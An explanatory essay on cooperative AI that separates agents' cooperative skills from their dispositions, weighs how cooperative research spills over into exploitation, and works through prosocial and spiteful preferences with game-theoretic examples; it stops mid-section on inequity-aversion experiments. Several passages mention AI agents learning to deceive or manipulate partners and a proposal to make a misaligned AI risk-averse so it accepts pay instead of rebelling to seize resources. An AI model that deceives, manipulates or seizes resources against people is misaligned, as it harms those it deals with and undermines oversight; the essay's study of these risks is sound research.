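# Training AI Agents to Want to Cooperate: Does It Avoid Making Them Better at Exploitation?

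## Cooperative skills, cooperative dispositions and spillover

Cooperative AI is the study of how agents (people, organisations, machines) can improve their joint welfare, and of how artificial intelligence can help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a programme for the field and groups the abilities it calls for into four categories: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. Much of the interest is in AI agents, which act on somebody's behalf, for example by negotiating a price, driving a car or answering mail. As firms deploy more of them, agents deal with other agents working for people whose interests only partly overlap.

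The abilities on that list can also be used to exploit others. An agent that can predict what a partner will accept can also predict what the partner will fail to notice, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. One proposal is to work less on agents' abilities and more on their inclinations. Judging it requires distinguishing the two, which is harder than it sounds, and identifying the unwanted side effects that research on either might have.

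### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, that is, by putting its own interest first at the others' expense, although all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, at the same moment and with no binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs, the row player's first:

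| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gains a player half a point whatever the partner does. It scores 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. So two players who each reason correctly about their own payoff both defect and score 0, when they could have scored 1 each by cooperating. A player who scores 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator is engaging in a small case of exploitation, which means gaining at another agent's expense by using its trust, ignorance or weakness.

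Cooperation can become the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, and that a player values a payoff one round away at a fraction δ (its discount factor) of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ), whereas defecting forever earns 1.5 once and nothing after that. Cooperating is therefore better when δ exceeds one third. Comparing cooperation with alternating between the two moves gives the same threshold. A player with δ = 0.2 and a player with δ = 0.5 may be equally good at the game, but the difference in how much they value later rounds is enough to make the first defect and the second cooperate.

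### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes capabilities from propensities in two calls for research proposals. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* defines a capability as what a system can do. A propensity is what a system tends to do, which *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* also calls a "disposition". A cooperative skill, then, is something an agent can do that helps it reach mutually beneficial outcomes, such as predicting a partner's move. A cooperative disposition is what the agent tends to do, among the things it can do, when its interests partly conflict with those of others.

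Deception clearly shows the difference between skill and disposition, and Cecilia Tilli uses it as an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Two agents may be equally good at composing a false message that a partner would believe, but differ in disposition because only one sends such messages whenever it would benefit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a system with strong communication skills may do badly at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate, not because it is incompetent. A test of skill alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use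 it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that cooperative skills and dispositions can vary separately in practice. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations. Each generation could inherit strategies that had done well before. Populations of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating at around 80 to 90 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4 started near 70 per cent and declined, and Google's Gemini was frequently below 60. Hammond and colleagues attribute the gap to dispositions because the models started with similar capabilities. That's suggestive, but models with similar general capabilities can still differ in how well they work out where a repeated game leads, and the study used models from 2024.

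### Two tests for the line

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose a way to tell capabilities from propensities when the label is in doubt. Hold the system fixed, vary its circumstances, and see which variation moves the behaviour. If the behaviour changes with the difficulty of the task, a capability is at work. If it changes with the incentives, a propensity is. Formally both are the same function, p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and fixed properties θ of the system. The difference lies in which features in π have the effect. (One trap for anyone reading this literature: Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities alike "dispositions", in the philosopher's sense in which a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. The foundation and Hammond and colleagues keep the word for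 propensities.)

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer another criterion, which is whether more is always better. For a capability they use the standard curve of educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A higher θ always improves the odds. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

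P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is now likely only between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless person would choose the chance of $500 and a timid person would choose the certain $10.

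They then shifted six families of language models along such scales by prompting alone, and the levels they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. A tendency can therefore change while the underlying network stays the same, which cleanly separates disposition from skill. The experiment tested a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, but not cooperativeness. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided scoring rubrics and test items for 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, altruism and temporal discounting (the rate at which an agent marks down later rewards). When the items were validated, a language model's labels came within one level of the intended ones at both ends in 83 per cent of cases. This validation did not measure how cooperative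 any AI system is.

### Hard cases

*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties on which these tests can be tried. The properties affect how encounters between agents turn out, and were drawn from a workshop at a 2025 researchers' retreat. Tilli groups them into five clusters: motivational drivers, modelling of self and others, communication and commitments, behaviour towards norms, and strategic intelligence. She does not claim that the properties are desirable, and notes that many can be read as either capabilities or propensities.

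Her entry on trustworthiness covers whether the agent keeps commitments even at a cost, and whether it avoids commitments that it may not be able to keep. Keeping a costly promise depends on the incentives, so an evaluator can test it by raising the reward for breaking the promise. Declining a promise it can't keep depends on the difficulty of the task, because the agent has to forecast its own performance. If a delivery agent sincerely promises Friday and arrives on Monday, it has failed on skill, but the customer can't easily tell that the promise was sincere.

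Punitiveness, the readiness to punish defectors, is a disposition by the incentive test. The foundation says it supports cooperation in some settings and worsens conflict in others, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. Tit-for-tat punishes about as mildly as a strategy can, but if one cooperative move registers as a defection by mistake, two tit-for-tat players start taking turns at defecting and average 0.5 a round each instead of 1. Two players who never forgive drop to 0 for good. Punitiveness therefore follows the same hill-shaped curve, with exploitation below the lower limit and wasted gains above the upper one. Hammond and colleagues call vengefulness "a crude instrument" for deterring defectors and prefer carefully calibrated punishment. That calibration is a skill, because it requires finding the two limits and working out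 whether the partner really defected.

Patience seems to be partly a disposition and partly an ability. The disposition is how much an agent values later rounds, which can be represented by a single number δ. Tilli puts patience among the motivational drivers. Romero and colleagues put it among the propensities, but also connect it with the Marshmallow Test, a well-known measure of the *ability* to delay gratification. An agent may value later rounds highly and still look impatient because it fails to trace a loss in round 12 back to its own defection in round 3. Unlike altruism, patience is not in itself about other agents. It favours cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, but it would equally favour a swindler's plan of ten honest rounds followed by one large theft.

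The most awkward case is an agent that cooperates because it is too incompetent to defect well. A language model might, for example, cooperate in every round because it has misread the payoffs. By the definition above, it has shown no cooperative disposition, since it was never able to defect to its own advantage. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (successfully displaying it), and a record of cooperative moves contains only performance.

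Varying the incentive won't reveal that an agent cooperates only because it is confused. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 1.5 to 15, the confused agent still cooperates, but so does a thoroughly devoted one. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the problem easier by stating the payoffs plainly and having the agent work out its best reply before offering the temptation again. Tilli warns that cooperation out of "strategic incompetence" could give false reassurance. How much of current models' cooperation is of this kind is an empirical question.

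Theory gives the warning some support. If two players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, each defects in the tenth because no later round depends on it. Cooperating in the ninth then can't change what happens in the tenth, so each defects there too, and so on back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues observe that this reasoning reaches the first round only if the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge has at least as many levels as the game has rounds. Players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating and score 1 a round, or 10 each in total, while the deep reasoners score 0. The "more is better" criterion therefore needs qualifying, because more skill improves an agent's odds at its own task but can make the joint outcome worse.

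With both tests in hand, a few of Tilli's entries sort as follows. The sorting applies the tests and is not her own.

| Property | Skill in it | Disposition in it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Predicting others' preferences and responses | None |
| Altruism | Little in the definition itself | Accepting a cost so that others benefit |
| Normative competence | Perceiving a group's norms and reasoning about them | None |
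| Normative compliance | Little in the definition itself | Following the norms it has identified |
| Deception | Misleading a partner successfully | Doing so when it pays |
| Trustworthiness | Judging which promises it can keep | Keeping them at a cost |
| Exploitability | Noticing that a partner is taking advantage | Bearing the cost of hitting back |

The entries classed as pure dispositions depend on skills listed elsewhere in the table. For example, an agent can't comply with a norm it hasn't perceived. Voudouris and colleagues call dispositions and capabilities "conceptually independent", while Hammond and colleagues say they "may not always be fully independent", giving the example of an agent that becomes more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. Both can be right, because two things can be separate by definition and still develop together. For anyone hoping to train a disposition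 without changing skill, this joint development matters more than the conceptual distinction.

### How training changes an agent

Developers mostly use two methods to instil dispositions. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. An agent trained this way on its own payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against a partner that always cooperates, will tend to settle on defection, because defecting earns it 1.5 and cooperating earns it 1.

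Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples or rewards, sometimes through reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, gives the example of Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" of 2022, which used written principles, such as a preference for harmless and ethical answers, to direct the fine-tuning of Claude. Tilli expects that this kind of fine-tuning is the main influence on the propensities of current models, and that their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how agents trained for other purposes will behave.

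Both methods adjust the same network of numerical weights, which aren't labeled as skills or dispositions. Rewarding a model for reaching agreements strengthens whatever produced them, which might be a greater willingness to settle or a better sense of what the other side will tolerate.

### Four kinds of spillover

Spillover is competence or harm that a line of research produces beyond its intended effect. It can occur in four places, and people often conflate them when they argue about "dangerous" or "safe" research.

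Spillover to general competence makes the trained model better at many kinds of tasks. For example, an agent trained on long repeated games might get better at planning for any purpose.

Spillover to exploitation makes the model better at gaining at others' expense. Dafoe and colleagues describe the mechanisms: understanding a partner includes understanding its weak points, learning to communicate where interests conflict means learning to send messages that others take for honest, and the ability to commit can be used for threats as well as promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation devotes a course unit, *Back-fire Risks*, to the problem. It can also arise unintentionally when agents train against each other and each learns to use the other's weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an agent whose interests partly conflicted with others' learned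 to manipulate them through a shared communication channel.

Spillover to other developers happens through published methods, data and code, even if the trained model is harmless or has been deleted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses this kind of transfer between states, where joint safety research may advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm.

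Spillover to the commercial value of AI makes agents more attractive to buyers, which plausibly brings in money and speeds up deployment. *Cooperative Agents* says that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that negotiates good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first. The foundation likewise doubts that anyone would deploy an altruistic agent that others can exploit. So research that protects cooperative agents from being cheated also makes them easier to sell.

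A project can have high spillover of one kind and low spillover of another. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds work by Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, on whether training data with many examples of behaviour that fits a goal, such as spite (a negative weight on other agents' welfare), make a model more likely to acquire that goal in later reinforcement learning. Such a study need not make any model more competent, at exploitation or anything else, but its spillover to other developers could be considerable, because anyone who learns which data make models spiteful also learns how to make them spiteful on purpose. Training an agent to dislike unequal outcomes probably adds little commercial value and may even reduce it; the foundation's course includes the question of why companies would avoid such training without outside pressure. If a firm privately trains an agent to haggle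 with strangers, the spillover to exploitation and to commercial value is high, but almost none reaches other developers as long as the firm keeps its method to itself.

The case for preferring work on dispositions depends mainly on exploitation, because the foundation's stated worry is about skills that help agents deceive and make coercive threats as readily as they help them reach agreement. A low score on exploitation doesn't settle the other three scores.

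## The argument for changing what agents want

Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that agents could use cooperative skills to exploit others, but they did not propose to prevent this by changing what agents want. They take agents' fundamental preferences as given. Getting a machine to want what its owner intends is the task of a neighbouring field, AI alignment, which they describe as working on "vertical" problems because the human has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, where several parties' preferences all count. If two self-driving cars want the same gap in traffic, for example, a cooperative AI researcher asks how they can settle the matter with the least delay for both, not how badly either should want the gap.

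### Why cooperative skill is hard to train alone

Researchers can improve agents' abilities and the institutions around them without changing the agents' preferences, but Dafoe and colleagues discuss how such improvements could do harm. Partners who have no conflict with each other can gain by harming outsiders. Criminals on anonymous online markets depend on reputation systems just as honest traders do, and bidders who cooperate well can rig an auction. Other harm comes from coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from another party through threats or force. Coercion draws on the same understanding, communication and commitment as cooperation.

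Researchers may be unable to train only the cooperative use of these abilities. Cooperation often depends on the power to punish. A legal contract, for example, helps two firms cooperate because each accepts penalties for breaking it. Competition between groups is also a good way to train cooperation within them, since rivals that improve together keep setting each other slightly harder problems. But an agent that learns teamwork by competing against other teams also learns how to beat them. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to train cooperative skill "without also training skill in coercion and competition". They leave open whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion, and whether researchers could build environments that test an agent's coercive disposition.

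### From safer skills to better preferences

Clifton and Martin (2022) argued in a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use, meaning useful for harm as well as for good. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". On this view, a project that advances a beneficial skill slowly may be better than one that advances it quickly but advances deception just as much. Comparing projects this way requires a measure of each kind of progress, and Clifton and Martin's work on such a measure was still at an early stage in 2022.

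The Cooperative AI Foundation has a policy of differential progress, which means supporting progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on those useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. For instance, predicting a partner's preferences well raises welfare when two agents plan a shared delivery route, but may lower it when one is selling the other insurance. The policy, like the seminar, is about choosing some skills over others and doesn't involve changing preferences. The foundation doesn't assume this choice is feasible, and in its call for work on capabilities it asks to what extent differential development is possible. Its *Research Grants 2025* gave especially high priority to both capabilities and propensities.

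*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference* is a series of posts about conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to the series, cooperative AI holds preferences fixed and does not aim to make agents prosocial. The series lists shaping preferences as a separate way to reduce conflict, for example by choosing training environments that don't favour spite. The reason is that some conflicts would remain however skilled the agents became. Two agents that can prove what they know and bind themselves to agreements can avoid fights caused by bluffing or fear of broken promises, but these abilities don't help if both agents prefer to fight.

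A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose two agents dispute a resource worth 10. A fight would destroy 4 and leave the remaining 6 to either agent with equal chance, so selfish agents expect 3 each from fighting and would rather split the resource at 5 each. Now suppose each agent subtracts *s* times the other's share from its own. At *s* = 0.5, the split is worth 2.5 to each agent and the fight 1.5, so they still prefer to split, but they gain only half as much by doing so. At *s* = 1.5, the split is worth −2.5 to each and the fight −1.5, so both prefer to fight. An uneven split doesn't help, because the two agents' values for any division add up to −5 and their values for the fight add up to −3, so at least one of them will always prefer to fight.

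Spite that strong is extreme, but milder spite also matters because it makes an agent more willing to risk a fight. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest several changes to training. Developers could stop selecting agents by their performance relative to one another, which rewards an agent for hurting its rivals. They could filter spiteful behaviour out of the human examples that models imitate. They could also replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that select for the same capabilities but not for spite. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally work to preserve them, so a change might last even if developers fail to align the system in other ways. They are only moderately confident that reducing spite would do more good than harm, partly because competitors may offer worse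 deals to an agent they no longer fear.

Hammond and colleagues devote a paragraph of their 2025 survey of multi-agent risks to cooperative dispositions. They list changes in motivation that have improved cooperation among simple learning agents in social dilemmas, including more concern for future rewards, a dislike of unequal outcomes and a penalty for inefficiency. They caution that developers can't always adjust agents' objectives, but think it may be feasible to reduce vengefulness, or a bias towards seeing interactions as zero-sum, by changing the training data or process. They present this as work to do alongside improving capabilities, and do not claim it is safer.

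A newer proposal, *Risk-Averse AIs* by the research organisation Forethought, recommends that AI companies consider making their systems risk-averse about resources, so that even a system with the wrong goals might choose to cooperate with people for pay. It favours constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. The standard formula for the value of *w* units of resources is 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger *a* means more aversion. With *a* = 0.5, 10 units are worth 0.993 and a million units almost exactly 1. Such an agent would take a 90 per cent chance of being paid 10 units over a 50 per cent chance of seizing a million, whereas a risk-neutral agent would rebel. Forethought expects the approach to work roughly when the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and to fail for an AI that is nearly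 certain to win. Making an agent risk-averse doesn't require changing its skills, but whether risk aversion is enough to make it cooperate depends on how skilled it is.

### The argument in five premises

These works supply the parts of an argument for preferring research on dispositions to research on skills, but none of them states it in full. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. Research on cooperative skill also makes agents better at exploitation.
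2. An agent's disposition can change while its skills stay fixed.
3. The training that changes the disposition teaches the agent little skill.
4. The changed disposition improves outcomes even among agents who would exploit it.
5. The methods and products of the research do no comparable harm elsewhere.

If all five are true, someone who wants agents to cooperate without becoming better at exploitation has good reason to work on dispositions first.

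Premise 2 can be true when premise 3 is false. Thousands of rewarded practice negotiations, for example, might make a model both fairer and more skilled, whereas a written instruction might make it fairer without changing its abilities. Premise 4 excludes dispositions that merely make an agent easy to exploit. Premise 5 covers harm to people other than the agent's partners, including harm through published methods.

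None of the works above explicitly claims low spillover, which is premise 3. Macé and colleagues come closest when they call their changes to training "potentially low-cost" and suggest tasks that select for the same capabilities without selecting for spite. But a low-cost change may still teach an agent new skills, and training that selects for the same capabilities may build them just as strongly. Macé and colleagues also say that researchers still need to demonstrate that reducing spite does not significantly harm competitiveness. That concern is about agents losing useful abilities, not about the dangerous ones they might gain, which are the subject of premise 3.

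Premise 1 differs from the other premises because it is about the alternative, research on skills. If it is false, research on dispositions may still be worthwhile, but avoiding exploitation is no longer a reason to prefer it.

### Does research on cooperative skill feed exploitation?

Premise 1 is supported mostly by arguments and examples. It is easy to see how predicting a partner or making a credible commitment could help an agent both cooperate and exploit, but much harder to say how much a given research project adds to each ability. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to work in 2025 and 2026 on developing practical measures of the capabilities behind coercion.

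The premise is probably too broad as stated, because some cooperative skills seem harder to misuse than others. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, may favour cooperation because an agent can ignore messages that don't help it. They suggest the same may be true of commitments that several parties make together. An agent that can commit itself without its partner's consent can threaten to destroy a shared resource unless the partner gives way, but a contract needs the partner's signature, and a partner who would lose by it has reason to refuse. Both safeguards can fail, because a gullible agent may not notice that the messages are hurting it, and a party may sign a contract under threat.

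Dafoe and colleagues also defend work on skills more generally. In their "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", they propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare on balance, even if coercive skill increases too. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will plausibly often be smaller. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Cooperative skill can also spread, because agents benefit from helping others become better cooperators.

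Suppose agents for two firms find a surplus of 10 in a deal and share it equally. Training would let the pair find 12, but it would also let a trained agent extract 3 from an untrained one. If both agents are trained, which is the case Dafoe and colleagues have in mind, their abilities to extract from each other cancel out and each firm gets 6 instead of 5.

Suppose instead that only one agent receives it, and the surplus rises only to 11 because finding the full surplus takes two trained agents. The trained agent's firm gets 5.5 + 3 = 8.5 and the other firm gets 2.5, half of what it had before. The hypothesis doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to gains that are broadly distributed. Yet unequal access seems likely wherever a company with a capable agent deals with customers who have a weaker one or none. The Cooperative AI Foundation has invited proposals on how unequal capabilities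 affect cooperation, among other questions. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives priority to realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, where researchers could compare a population in which every agent has a skill with one in which only a few do.

Destructive threats are a problem even when both agents have the training. If there is a probability *q* that one of them carries out a threat that destroys the whole surplus, the expected total is 12(1 − *q*), which is less than the original 10 when *q* exceeds one sixth. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that merely transfers wealth, but they expect deterrence often to cancel out destructive powers as well. They give the example of nuclear powers, which have greatly moderated their aggression against each other. This is weak evidence about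 a rare disaster, because even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, there would have been a 47 per cent chance of getting through 75 years without one. Deterrence also assumes that each side minds the destruction, which the very spiteful agents in the earlier example do not, so even the argument that coercive skills cancel out depends partly on what agents want.

The historical evidence for broad competence is also mixed. Dafoe and colleagues point to the growth of ever larger cooperative structures, from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to states, as a sign that inclusive cooperation tends to outperform parasitism and rivalry. But they also think competition between groups plausibly drove this growth. States, for example, are better than tribes both at keeping peace among their members and at conquering their neighbours.

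Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Research that makes an individual agent better at predicting others or committing itself probably does help agents exploit others, and the danger is greatest when few agents have the ability or when threats are destructive. The objection applies much less to research on contracts or trusted mediators. Collusion gives no clear reason to work on dispositions rather than skills, because two pricing agents that care about each other's profits may keep prices high at their customers' expense just as effectively as two that are skilled at coordinating.

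### If the skills will arrive anyway

Research on cooperative skill may have very little effect on which skills agents end up with, though the comparison so far has assumed that it matters. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference* credits Dafoe with naming, in private communication, the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AIs. This could plausibly happen without any dedicated research. Developers will want agents to get better at predicting people and communicating with them because both skills are useful in so many jobs, and an agent that loses by conflict has a reason to learn to avoid it.

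The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this possibility when it chooses what to fund. It judges neglectedness by asking "Is this work likely to be done anyway?", and it prioritises improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support. Suppose that in two years general progress would produce agents that are excellent at modelling negotiating partners, and that a research project brings this forward by three months. The project is then responsible for only three months of better agreements and three months of better swindles. If the skills are coming anyway, there is less reason either to do the research or to avoid it.

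The same claim mostly supports working on dispositions. Becoming better at negotiating doesn't make an agent less spiteful, and the more skilled agents are in general, the more the outcome depends on how they choose to use their skills. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference* tentatively names research on the origins of conflict-seeking preferences as one of its two most promising directions. The other is research on bargaining, to prevent AI systems that try to follow their overseers' wishes from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions.

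The first reservation is that cooperative skills may arrive too late. The series on AGI conflict points out that competitive pressure could make it risky for early systems to adopt technologies that help them cooperate, and that credible commitment and disclosure face computational obstacles. An AI might therefore be able to fight a destructive war before it is able to avoid one, and research on the skills of avoiding conflict could matter a great deal during that period. The second is that developers may also improve some dispositions without outside help. They have an obvious commercial reason to remove vindictiveness towards customers, but less reason to make an agent care about the strangers it bargains with.

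If agents will gain exploitative skills whether or not researchers study them, the best reason to work on dispositions is that it could change how agents use those skills. This makes premise 4 more important, because cooperative agents would have to deal with increasingly capable exploiters, and a disposition that improves outcomes only among well-meaning partners would become less useful.

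## Prosocial preferences

The most direct way to change how an agent uses its skills is to make it care about the agents it deals with. An agent has a prosocial preference when its own objective includes a positive weight on others' welfare. With two agents, the simplest version is

U = own payoff + *a* × other's payoff

An agent with *a* = 0 is selfish, and one with *a* = 1 values its partner's gains as much as its own. Psychologists use a similar scale for people, called social value orientation. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes prosocial people as maximising collective welfare (*a* = 1) and competitive people as maximising the gap between their own outcome and other people's (*a* = −1).

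### Cooperating without predicting the partner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, an agent facing a cooperator gets 1 + *a* by cooperating and 1.5 − 0.5*a* by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets −0.5 + 1.5*a* by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In both cases cooperation is better once *a* exceeds one third. The threshold is the same because cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1.5, so it is better whenever 1.5*a* exceeds 0.5.

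An agent with *a* = 0.5 therefore only needs to know the payoffs to cooperate. It doesn't have to predict its partner's move, and it doesn't need later rounds to make cooperation worthwhile. This is close to the best possible case for working on dispositions, because changing a single number turns a defector into a cooperator without requiring any skill at understanding others.

This agent loses points when it meets a selfish defector. It gets −0.5 a round and the defector gets 1.5, so after 100 rounds it has lost 50 points and the defector has gained 150. But under the agent's own objective, each round is worth −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would get by defecting back, so further reinforcement learning on the same objective won't train it to stop cooperating. The person it works for may see only the lost 50 points. Cooperating only with partners who cooperate would limit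 the loss, but the agent would have to track what its partners do.

An agent with a weight just above one third would also still find many kinds of exploitation attractive. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is wasteful, because the agent gains 0.5 while its partner loses 1.5. Overcharging a customer by 10 only transfers money, so it is worth 10 − 10*a* to the agent, which is positive for every *a* below 1. An agent with *a* = 0.5 would therefore always cooperate in this Prisoner's Dilemma but still overcharge any customer who failed to notice. At *a* = 1 it no longer gains from the overcharge. Above 1 it would prefer that the customer had the money, and two such agents dividing a sum would each try to give all of it to the other.

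### Spite and the Stag Hunt

Spite is a negative *a*. It makes no visible difference in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish agent defects anyway. The damage shows up in games where selfish agents could have cooperated, such as the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues use a version with these payoffs:

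| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

If two selfish players both hunt stag, neither can gain by switching alone, so the outcome is an equilibrium. A player with weight *a* gets 1 + *a* by staying with the stag and −1.2*a* by switching to hare, so it stays only if *a* is at least about −0.45. A player with *a* = −0.5 would switch, giving up 1 point to make its partner lose 2.2.

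Both players hunting hare is an equilibrium too, and no amount of kindness removes it. A player who switches to stag alone gets −1.2 and leaves its partner at 0, so there is no benefit to the partner for *a* to multiply. The player has to estimate the probability *p* that its partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag is the better choice when

*p* > 1.2 / (2.2 × (1 + *a*))

which comes to 55 per cent for a selfish player, 36 per cent at *a* = 0.5 and 27 per cent at *a* = 1. A prosocial preference makes the player willing to cooperate on weaker evidence, but it still needs evidence. An agent can do without prediction in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of that game's payoffs, and many situations in which people want agents to cooperate are more like the Stag Hunt.

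### Making spite less likely

In their 2023 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. This definition is broader than a fixed negative weight because it includes vengefulness towards those who seem to have wronged the agent and hostility towards a particular group. To describe either with the formula, *a* would have to change with the partner or the partner's past behaviour.

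Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training might produce spite. Training may reward harm directly. For instance, scoring an agent by its lead over a rival amounts to setting *a* = −1. Spite may also benefit an agent because other agents concede more to one that seems willing to suffer in a fight. An agent may copy spite from people, who often retaliate even when it harms them. It may also learn from human negotiators, who frequently overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss.

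The remaining route is poor generalisation. Suppose agents in training all cooperate because any defection would bring permanent punishment. Since nobody defects, nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. An agent may then respond to a real partner's first mistake with this untested punishment.

The remedies are coarse because most of them change the games and examples used in training rather than specify how the agent should treat each partner. Besides the changes described earlier, Macé and colleagues suggest removing games like Chicken, where a player does better by seeming ready to crash, and telling the people who give demonstrations what behaviour to avoid. Developers could also add some reward for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses in them.

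Removing a bad disposition this way probably requires less skill from the agent than adding a good one. Moving *a* from −0.5 to 0 lets an agent ignore its partner's payoff. It may also remove a reason to learn about others, since a spiteful agent has to represent what they want in order to frustrate it. Moving *a* from 0 to 0.5 instead gives the agent a reason to find out its partner's payoff. But Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and say researchers still lack good tests for telling this from spite. To deter cheats without ever taking revenge, an agent therefore still needs skill in calibrating punishment.

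Removing spite also achieves less, because it restores the stag equilibrium but an agent at *a* = 0 still defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The change may not last either. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. In the first, an AI's goals depend heavily on motives it forms early in training, so developers would need to influence those motives reliably. In the second, its goals depend mainly on the training objective and on what kinds of goals networks learn most easily, so developers would need the network not to favour a goal that it hides during training. It is unclear which possibility is closer to the truth.

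### Guilt and envy in learning agents

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere tried to build social preferences into small neural networks that learned simple video games by reinforcement learning. These agents are much simpler than current language models, but the experiments are useful because the researchers could change the reward without changing the game.

Most of the experiments used versions of two games for five players, in which each apple a player collects earns 1 point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Players can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target. Selfish learning agents do badly at both games, because they don't clean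 enough in Cleanup and collect apples too fast in Harvest.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. They adapted a formula from behavioural economics, in which player *i*, one of *N*, values its reward rᵢ as

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

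with each sum running over the other players. The α term lowers the agent's value when others are ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term lowers it when the agent is ahead, which they compare to guilt. Because players earn apples at different moments, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

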